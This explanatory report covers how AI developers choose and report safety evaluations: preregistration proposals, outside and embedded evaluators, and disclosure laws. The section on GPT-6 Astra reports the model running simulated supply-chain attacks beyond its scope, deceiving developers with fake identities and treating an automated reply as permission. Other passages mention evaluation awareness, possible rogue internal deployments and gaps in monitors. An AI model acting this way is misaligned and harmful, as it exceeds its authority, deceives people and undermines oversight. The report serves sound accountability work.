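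There is little sign that developers have adopted any of these formats. *Evaluation Cards* describes most earlier formats as proposals on paper and notes that forms evaluators must fill in by hand have rarely been widely used. Thirty organisations contributed results to its database, but this does not commit them to reporting later results. Preregistration is also rare. Gringras, who registered his own study of scaffolds, calls it "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. The UK's AI Security Institute is an exception, and has said that preregistration speeds up its work while maintaining quality.

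The table compares what each proposal could reveal if developers followed it honestly.

| Proposal | Selection it would help expose | Selection it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Testing only with safeguards on; weak elicitation; a danger threshold chosen after the result | A test left out of the report; selection in other fields, such as hacking |
| Audit cards | Testers with too little time or access; testers with a conflict of interest | A test that nobody mentions; the best of several checkpoints |
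| EvalCards | Gaps in the description of a published test | A test left out of the report |
| Evaluation Cards | Unstated settings; a developer's score that differs from an outsider's; a public benchmark that only rivals report | Private tests; whether a developer ran a benchmark it did not report |
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | A benchmark that does not fit its stated purpose | A test left out of the report; much of the selection in safeguard tests |
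| Public preregistration with a final report | Dropped tests; changed scoring; a different checkpoint; a late report | A test that the developer never registered, or ran secretly before registering |

### Why a checklist cannot show a missing test

Most of STREAM's criteria apply to one published test at a time. Suppose a developer runs five biology tests and the model does worryingly well on two. If the developer publishes the other three and documents them fully, it gets full marks for all of them. A reader who works through the checklist finds no gap, because the score is

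completeness = items reported ÷ items required for the published tests.

Leaving out a test can raise the score, because it removes the test from both the numerator and the denominator. A developer that documents three tests at 90% and a fourth at 50% averages 80%, but it would average 90% if it left out the fourth.

A checklist could also ask whether the developer ran any other tests. This would help a little, because a developer hiding a result would have to lie rather than stay silent. But readers would have no record to check the answer against.

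The *Evaluation Cards* website shows what developers have not disclosed next to what they have, on the principle that "Silence about a safety benchmark is itself information." If nine developers publish a score on a public benchmark and a tenth does not, readers can ask why, but they would not know to ask about a private test that nobody has mentioned.

### Registering a plan before testing

*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out a six-phase procedure for preregistering evaluations. In the first three phases, evaluators decide what they want to learn, choose tests and methods of analysis, and write a project plan, which they file in a repository that records the date. In the last three, they collect the data, analyse it, and file a final report alongside the plan, explaining every deviation from it.

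A developer that has registered five tests can still withhold two of the results, but readers will see that two are missing. They can also see whether the developer changed its scoring and whether the change favoured the model. Carro and colleagues complain that current system cards include very little about whether the developer ran other benchmarks and why it chose the ones it reported. A public plan would provide this information for the registered tests.

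A serious weakness of this procedure is that a developer could run the tests before filing its plan, and the time stamp wouldn't reveal it. The developer could try ten tests privately, register the six with good results and then publish all six as promised. Carro and colleagues suggest letting outsiders comment on the plan, because even a small required change makes it harder to pass off old results as new ones.

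Registering a test before the model exists gives stronger protection, because nobody can run the analysis first. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) did this in a study of p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives the result they want. The study first worked out its methods on 14 existing models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. On 25 March 2026 it registered the data, 11 configurations, the scoring, the rules for excluding answers and a rule for which future models would count. It later tested the six models that qualified.

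A developer could likewise register its safety tests before it finishes training a model, though it would still need to test checkpoints along the way. Carro and colleagues suggest stating in advance which tests will track progress during development and which will measure the final model. The developer can then run the progress tests as often as it likes while reserving the others for the final model.

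Preregistration does less to stop developers from choosing which tests to run. A developer that expects a bad result can leave the test out of its plan. But if the plan is public, outsiders can point out the gap while there is still time to add the test, so lack of time is a less convincing excuse.

PREP-Eval has had no real trial at a frontier developer. Carro and colleagues applied it to five existing studies and a hypothetical one, and aimed it mainly at small and medium-sized teams. They don't explain how to turn results into a release decision, so a developer would have to add its danger thresholds to the plan.

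### An entry for an imaginary release

Suppose a developer plans to release a new model in June. The table shows an entry that combines PREP-Eval's plan and final report with the danger thresholds and redaction rules from STREAM. All the figures are invented.

| Item | Registered on 2 March | Reported on 1 June |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 400 private biology questions; 40 hacking tasks; 1,000 attacks with planted instructions | All three |
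| Checkpoint | The version customers will get, with a helpful-only variant of it for biology and hacking | The released version for planted instructions; an earlier version, from 4 May, for the other two |
| Elicitation | Highest reasoning setting; search and coding tools; ten attempts at each hacking task; attacks with and without safeguards | As registered |
| Scoring | Share of biology questions right, with a 95% interval; hacking tasks solved at least once; successful attacks | Biology 57% (52% to 62%); hacking 16 of 40; attacks 6 with safeguards and 80 without |
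| Threshold | Biology: extra safeguards unless the whole interval is below 60%. Hacking: no release at 20 tasks or more. Attacks: no release at 10 or more with safeguards | Extra biology safeguards required; the other two results below their limits |
| Publication date | Release day, or 30 June if there is no release | Release day |
| Permitted redactions | Questions, model answers and attack methods, all of which a government institute will see; no redaction of scores, sample sizes or conclusions | As registered, with a statement from the institute |
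| Deviations | The developer will give the date, the reason and the result under the original plan | Two, explained below |

The biology score shows why the developer should fix the threshold beforehand. Without a registered rule, the developer could have seen the 57% score and reported that the model was below the 60% limit. But the registered rule uses the top of the interval, 62%, so the developer has to add the extra safeguards.

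The fallback publication date covers models that never reach customers. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have published its test results for GPT-6.1 Astra even though it shelved the model. Deciding in advance what to redact also stops a developer from citing security to withhold a bad score after seeing it.

The first deviation concerns three hacking tasks that crashed because of faulty software. The developer repaired and reran them, which raised the number of solved tasks from 14 to 16. Since the change made the model look more dangerous, it gives readers little reason for suspicion. The second deviation is more troubling because the biology and hacking scores come from a version of the model that nobody can use. On 25 May the developer changed the model to fix a safety problem, then repeated only the planted-instruction test because it was short of time. Readers therefore know which tests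 to ask the developer to repeat to find out whether the final version would score higher.

### Publishing every score

An outside evaluator can follow a simpler rule and publish every score. Singh and colleagues proposed this for unreleased models on Chatbot Arena, which has not adopted it. A developer could still test ten variants and release the best, but the other nine scores would be public.

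Developers would help readers even by reporting only the number of attempts. In the earlier example of ten equally good checkpoints and 200 harmful requests, the best measured refusal rate averaged 93.3%, while the true rate was 90%. A reader who knows there were ten checkpoints can subtract 1.54 standard errors, or about 2.7 percentage points, to get an estimate of 90.6%. If all ten scores are public, the reader can also check whether the checkpoints are equally good. Luck alone would give the scores a standard deviation of about two points. If the actual standard deviation is five points, luck accounts for less than a fifth of the variance, and the checkpoint with the highest score probably is better than most of the others.

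Developers may object that the rule would publicise the failures of rough prototypes. They might then submit fewer models, and outsiders would catch fewer problems. The tester could reduce this risk by publishing the scores only when the developer releases a model from the same series, or after a fixed period. When a developer runs tests on its own computers, nobody else holds the scores, so the rule depends on the developer's honesty or on someone inspecting its records.

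### What registration changed in medicine

Turner and colleagues' 2008 study of antidepressants also measured how much selective publication inflated the drugs' apparent benefit. The average effect was 32% larger in journal articles than in the US regulator's records, and the difference ranged from 11% to 69% for individual drugs.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined whether results changed once researchers had to name their main outcome in advance. It covered 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. The American trial registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000.

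| Publication date | Trials | Significant benefit on the main outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2000 | 30 | 17 (57%) |
| 2000 or later | 25 | 2 (8%) |

Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. Without registration, the researchers could have presented one of those measures as the main outcome. The difference between earlier and later trials does not prove that registration caused the whole drop, because other things also changed. For example, ordinary treatment improved, which may have left less room for a new drug to help. But the share of trials that used a placebo did not change, so testing drugs against stronger alternatives is a poor explanation for the drop.

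Registration does not stop researchers from switching outcomes, and in the 2009 study that Prieto and colleagues cite, most switches favoured significant results. In *COMPare*, Goldacre and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against their plans. On average, the articles correctly reported 76% of the planned main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and each added about five new outcomes without saying so. The team wrote to the journals about 58 of the trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The team could find the switches because it had the plans, but many readers of the original articles would never have learned that outcomes had been switched.

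AI developers could evade registration more easily than drug companies can. A drug trial may take years and involve hundreds of patients and doctors, so a company would struggle to run one secretly and register it afterwards. A developer can run many safety tests in an afternoon, and only a few employees need to know. The drop from 57% to 8% is therefore good evidence that advance plans can change what researchers report, but it isn't a reliable estimate of how large the effect would be in AI.

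### Objections to preregistration

Safety testers often find problems through unplanned follow-up of strange results. Preregistration allows this as long as they label the unplanned work. Gringras had to depart from his plan when he realised that the questions he had registered as a test of sycophancy did not measure it. He added a proper sycophancy test in a dated addendum and kept the old questions as a comparison. He also ran an unplanned experiment on question formats and labelled it exploratory. A developer that finds an unexpected danger should publish it at once, even if the test was not in the plan. It should be more careful with a reassuring result from an unplanned test, because that test may be one of several it tried.

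Developers also release models quickly. Carro and colleagues concede that PREP-Eval is a poor fit for very short timelines. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, note that preregistration can add to researchers' stress and lengthen projects, though researchers who have used it still recommend it. A developer that releases several models a year could register a standing plan, as the p-hacking team did for future models, and then file only the changes, which would take less work than the first plan.

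A public plan needs to name the test and the number of questions, but it can keep the questions themselves private so that later models do not train on the answers. Evaluators already keep questions private. Scale AI built DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions, with a NIST centre and kept the data private, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that in July 2026 NIST also started a programme that tests models on datasets their developers cannot see. However, readers cannot judge the quality of private questions for themselves.

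Some plans may be too sensitive to publish, for instance because they reveal which attacks worry the developer most. PREP-Eval allows a developer to register privately with a trusted body. A developer can also publish a cryptographic hash of the plan, which is a short string of characters computed from the file. The hash does not reveal the plan, but changing one word of the plan would produce a different hash. When the developer later shows the plan to a government institute, the institute can check that it has not changed since the hash was published.

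A developer could still get around hashing by publishing hashes of five different plans and revealing only the one that its results happened to fit. A registry could prevent this by numbering each developer's entries and requiring the developer to reveal every plan, at least to the institute. PRML, the project that cited the NIST draft, is meant to make tampering with such advance commitments detectable, but it is at an early stage, and its creator has reported a first conversation about a pilot.

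*Evaluation Cards* warns that readers may mistake thorough paperwork for good testing, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against using STREAM directly to judge whether a model is safe. An evaluator can get full marks for review on an audit card by admitting that nobody reviewed the work and explaining why. Preregistration has the same problem, since a developer can register an easy test, run it as planned and publish the reassuring score on time.

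## Testing and auditing by outsiders

An outside tester can choose a harder test than the developer would have registered, and can publish a result that the developer would have left out. But outsiders usually need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and the developer can attach conditions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that developers usually grant deeper access under individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can therefore strongly influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and whether anyone publishes it.

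### What makes an outside test a check

Outside testing limits a developer's ability to choose favorable tests if the tester chooses the tests and has enough time and access to run them properly. It limits the developer's ability to withhold unfavorable results if the tester can publish without the developer's approval. Both protections may be weaker when the developer chooses or pays the testers, because testers who want more work have a reason to be lenient.

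The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US government's testing centre rely on voluntary arrangements with developers. METR and Apollo Research also need permission to test unreleased models. OpenAI says it lets outside teams apply their own methods, but it still decides which teams to invite. Outsiders have more freedom when a model's weights are public. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the evaluations of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5.5 as partnerships, and one of DeepSeek and Qwen models as having no company involvement.

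Testers also need to see the right version of the model. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it had given outside assessors early checkpoints of o3 as well as the final launch candidates. A tester who sees both can check whether an early result still holds for the model customers will get. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* describes a similar comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol with pre-release checkpoints. AISI has run pre-mitigation tests on several OpenAI models with the cyber classifiers that block hacking attempts switched off.

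A rushed test can miss what a model is able to do, and the developer can still cite the low score as independent support for its safety claims. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR had less time to test o3 and o4-mini than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI denied compromising on safety.

Outside testers differ most in what they can publish. AISI and METR publish their own reports, while Apollo's findings have often appeared in developers' system cards. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it includes outside findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which lets OpenAI decide which findings to include.

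Developers sometimes accept unflattering reports. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than in earlier outside evaluations. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without authorisation, but could not have made them very robust.

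### GPT-6 Astra in two accounts

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it on 3 September 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test in which the institute asked the model to complete a cybersecurity exercise and checked whether it attacked targets outside the exercise. Other AI models simulated the whole environment, so Astra could not harm any real system. The institute had switched off the cyber classifiers.

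Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra carried a supply-chain attack through to the end in 29.2% of its runs. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never completed one. Such attacks reach victims through software they rely on. Astra created fake identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets.

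On launch day, OpenAI said in its safety overview that Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and stronger at "staying within its authorized scope". In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. The overview does not mention the simulated attacks.

Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that OpenAI's launch announcement left out AISI's independent findings, but that the system card described simulated supply-chain attacks, fake identities and cases in which Astra went ahead without human approval. These details match AISI's account so closely that the card is probably describing the same tests.

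Both accounts of Astra could be accurate. OpenAI's simulation used the coding tasks of its own staff, while AISI modelled its scenarios on earlier incidents in which AI systems had attacked real targets during cybersecurity tests. A model may behave worse in a hacking exercise than in everyday work. AISI also warns that Astra may have acted differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither older model did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval.

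But OpenAI made a general claim about authorised scope in the overview and reported only in the card that an outside test of the same trait had found the opposite. This is good evidence that the overview made the model look safer than the full record did, but weak evidence of intent, especially as OpenAI disclosed other bad news there. The summary in the card also refers readers to limitations caused by "evaluation awareness", a model's ability to notice that it is being tested, but OpenAI left that sentence out of the web version.

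AISI published its figures on 28 September, 25 days after the launch. Because AISI could publish them itself, readers did not have to rely on OpenAI's description of the tests.

Outside testers make mistakes too. In December, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. But Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI acknowledging that a misconfiguration had given the models more access at the start than it intended. This made the task easier, so the models may have looked more dangerous as a result. AISI disclosed the mistake and plans to correct it in the next version.

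### Access and secrecy in 2026

AISI did not get to test Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release on 1 September 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Anthropic had given access to similar organisations in the United States. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the US had access.

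AISI had published unflattering findings about Mythos 5, so Anthropic might have had a reason to avoid another test. But Anthropic excluded every foreign organisation, which makes it less likely that the decision was aimed at AISI.

Politico reported that the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna with AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this policy applied to every new frontier model. Neither company had answered ITPro's questions by the time ITPro published its article. If Politico's report is right, a developer could lose an outside tester without choosing to. Opus 5.5 still received some outside testing, because METR evaluated it in partnership with Anthropic. AISI has since tested GPT-6.2 Astra, but its December results cover only OpenAI's models.

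US government testing does little to replace AISI's public reports. Under the voluntary framework that the White House completed by early August, developers give the government access up to 30 days before release. According to CBS News, Altman called the process "productive" and said OpenAI had submitted Astra. Companies do not have to disclose whether they took part, so a company could announce only the reviews that went well. The framework remained confidential in September, although the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit, had urged the White House to release it.

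The government was more open in 2024. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* describes a joint evaluation of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet that the US AI Safety Institute (the forerunner of today's centre) published with its British counterpart. The institutes reported that attackers could get past the model's safeguards and obtain "answers that should have been prevented". Anthropic publicly welcomed the testing.

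A government body can also publish test results without identifying which system produced them. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. It gave two of the chatbots a scenario about a mass-casualty attack and the other two a scenario about disrupting the electricity grid. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that within 12 hours of testing, each chatbot had supplied information that could help plan an attack. In its November report, the GAO withheld its prompts and did not say which chatbot produced which results, because disclosure might help others repeat the experiments.

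This is a good reason to withhold the prompts but a weaker one to withhold the names, although naming the chatbots could direct attackers to the easiest one. Without the names, readers cannot compare a chatbot's results with the safeguard scores its developer published. Even with the names, readers could not have ranked the four chatbots, because the scenarios differed and the tests were not statistically representative.

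All four companies said they had improved their safeguards since the tests. OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 of the responses on GPT-6 Astra, and said the newer model generally refused more often and gave safer alternatives. The GAO's report contains no independent check of that claim, so the public again depends on OpenAI's own test of the current model.

### Levels of assurance

Outside assessments range from a few weeks of testing to years of work inside a company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence each kind deserves:

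| Level | Duration | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Tests several versions of a model, with safety classifiers on and off; relies heavily on what the company says about itself |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Also sees samples of training and testing logs, records of computing use and internal documents; interviews staff; repeats some of the company's own tests |
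| AAL-3, high | Several years | Has full access to the model's internals and can examine any area of concern |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Looks for deliberate deception, with a full understanding of the company's systems, hardware and management |

The researchers recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They consider the two highest levels currently unachievable. Many of them work for organisations that carry out outside assessments, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, so they have an interest in more auditing.

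An AAL-1 auditor could show that a developer's published score was too favourable, but would probably not discover a test the developer had kept secret. An AAL-2 auditor could compare the testing logs with the system card and ask about any missing results. This would partly supply the list of tests that outsiders now lack, without requiring the auditor to judge whether the model is safe. But a company that supplies only samples of its logs could leave out the incriminating ones. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that audits at the two lower levels are better at finding mistakes than fraud.

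They also warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor examines a company's most visible or best-behaved system and misses a riskier one. A favourable report on a public chatbot may be correct without covering a more capable model that only staff can use. They therefore want auditors to assess the whole company.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that these "embedded" evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's. They could watch a model during training, follow decisions about it and talk to staff. An evaluator with this access might learn of tests that the developer never reported.

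Anthropic's Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence". But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, cites anonymous sources who said that both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. Reuters also saw a contract that can prevent evaluators from publishing confidential information without a company's consent. Such a clause may simply protect trade secrets, but it could also stop evaluators from publishing the evidence behind an unfavourable finding.

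On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table gives the terms of three of these arrangements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
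|---|---|---|---|
| Team or duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data and records | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and many transcripts |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Anything outside the agreed scope | Anything outside the agreed scope, unless OpenAI approves a request |
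| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can ask for redactions; no results on internal-only models |

Anthropic gives some outside evaluators less freedom than it gives METR. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest tier need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in that tier. Anthropic says it may give SecureBio more access and publication rights after the review.

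Transluce cannot publish results for models that OpenAI keeps internal, even if it finds serious misconduct, which leaves a large gap in the arrangement. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. Transluce will also tell the public what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

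Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to an explanation from Apollo quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the pilot.

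Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports her criticism and OpenAI's reply that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that the company expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but says it does not meet Altman's pledge. Transluce's description of its own access as not comparable to "employee-like" access supports this view.

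Employees may also hesitate to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC report reposted by Formosa Deportiva. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

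Outside reviews have already produced unfavourable results. According to METR, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to detect misbehaviour by its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. METR published the findings in October, before OpenAI announced the embedded programme. It has also reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. In its next assessment at OpenAI, METR will look for misaligned behaviour during the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour. METR will set its own priorities, but only within that run.

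### When companies choose and pay their auditors

The best experimental evidence on this problem comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. The sample was 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, according to the development research organisation 3ie. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

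The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- Independent agencies repeated a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors received a bonus for accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were typically higher. The new system greatly reduced the share of plants that auditors falsely reported as complying, and plants under it also cut their pollution. Because the plants were assigned at random, the reforms are the likely cause of both improvements. But the researchers introduced the reforms together, so the experiment does not show how much of the bias came from payment, the choice of auditor or the lack of checks.

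Some AI evaluators face similar pressures. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its embedded evaluation, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The two companies already run a joint business group, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture would have more to lose from a dispute with Anthropic than an evaluator without those ties, though this doesn't show that it will be lenient.

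Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. It may still depend on OpenAI in another way, because it hopes to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027 and needs OpenAI to grant it access. Central funding would not solve this problem unless someone other than the developer also decided who got access.

The Gujarat result may apply only partly to AI evaluation. Many AI evaluators are non-profits whose influence depends on a reputation for independence, and METR and AISI have published findings that developers probably did not welcome. This may make them less prone to bias than Gujarat's auditors. But AI evaluators are harder to check. An inspector can measure a plant's emissions again, whereas two competent testers can get very different scores from the same AI model. For example, METR's score for Claude Sonnet 3.6 on AI research tasks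 was more than twice Anthropic's. A lenient evaluator could therefore attribute a low score to honest differences in elicitation.

In a similar system for AI, developers could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could assign evaluators at random and have a second team repeat some of the tests. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company, and for standard terms that would stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, though they do not go as far as this. Random assignment would need a pool of evaluators whom developers had already cleared for security. OpenAI, for example, insists on approving Transluce's embedded staff. Developers would also have to accept the evaluator they were given. The plants in Gujarat had to use the assigned auditor, but an AI developer in a voluntary scheme could refuse or withdraw.

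## What the law requires developers to disclose

A developer can refuse an outside evaluator under a voluntary scheme, but three American states and the European Union have passed laws on what developers of the most capable models must report if they do business there. All of these laws cover test results, but none requires a developer to publish the result of every test it runs.

### What developers must report, and to whom

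The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires a "large frontier developer" to publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large frontier developer is a company that trains one and, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The report must summarise the catastrophic risk assessments the developer carried out under its safety framework, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report.

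SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. It covers only the risk that a model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model would have to do this by giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, by committing cyberattacks or serious crimes without human supervision, or by escaping control. The reporting duty therefore excludes most tests of bias, sycophancy or false statements. Smaller frontier developers have to publish only basic facts, such as a model's release date and intended uses.

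SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer sets danger thresholds and checks whether a model has crossed them, but the developer chooses the tests and the law sets no required score. Once the developer publishes the framework, failing to follow it is a violation.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended (New York State Senate, 2026), has almost the same reporting requirements. So does Illinois' SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), but it also requires developers to publish the summaries in a machine-readable format and hire an independent auditor every year. Illinois is the first state to require such audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis,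 but the final law does not require them.

EU law requires developers to disclose more to the regulator than to the public. Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must evaluate them, record the results in technical documentation, and give that documentation to the European Commission's AI Office on request. Companies can show compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice. Those that sign it must send the AI Office a Model Report on each such model, including its evaluations. They must publish a summary of the report only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

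| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All results or a summary? | Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments and results | Same as California | Same, in machine-readable form | Evaluation results for the regulator; a summary for the public |
| Public or authority? | Public; a state office for risks from internal use | Same | Same, plus an auditor | AI Office; the public only where necessary |
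| Who chooses the tests? | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, within general requirements; the AI Office can run its own |
| What may the developer redact? | Material that would harm trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Same | Same, but the auditor sees the full text | In the public version, sensitive business information and details that would weaken safeguards |
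| Penalty for a misleading statement | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Same as New York | For misleading information given to the AI Office, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 | Starts 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | In force, with fines available since August 2026 |

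SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier models and artificial intelligence including capacity building*, and is the only one of the three state laws in force in December 2026. New York's law takes effect later, according to New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). The start date for Illinois's transparency reports is unclear. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists a company registration requirement and whistleblower protection for 2027, and frameworks and audits for 2028. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, puts the reports in 2028, but the enacted text gives them no separate start date. This uncertainty matters little for a company that has to publish the same report in California.

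The law lets developers withhold some results from the public. SB 53 does not require a transparency report for a model that only the developer's own staff use. The developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but these summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. OpenAI therefore did not have to publish a transparency report on GPT-6.1 Astra when it shelved the model.

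A bad test result also rarely counts as a "critical safety incident", which a developer must report to the state within 15 days. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count as one, but not if this happens in a test designed to bring out that behaviour.

### Ten tests, seven in the report

Suppose a large developer runs ten tests on a model before releasing it, three go badly, and its transparency report describes only the other seven. Whether this breaches California law depends on what the three tests measured and what the report says about the other seven.

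If the three tests measured bias, the developer has broken no reporting duty, because bias is not a catastrophic risk under SB 53. If they were the developer's only hacking tests, and its framework treats hacking as a catastrophic risk, the developer has probably breached its duty by leaving out a whole assessment.

The case is harder if all ten tests concerned biological weapons and the developer concluded from them that the model was below its danger threshold. SB 53 does not define "assessment". If each test is an assessment, three are missing from the report. If the assessment is the overall judgement about biological weapons, the developer has summarised it, and a summary can leave out individual tests.

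California might have a better case under SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Seven reassuring scores could mislead readers if the other three were worrying. But the ban does not apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, and the developer might argue that the three tests were faulty. A note recording the fault before the scores came in would support this defence, while an email asking staff to drop the tests because the scores looked bad would probably defeat it.

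The developer would be in a much weaker position if its report claimed that the model had passed every test. It would also commit a violation if its framework had promised to publish all results, so a developer that promises less is harder to penalise.

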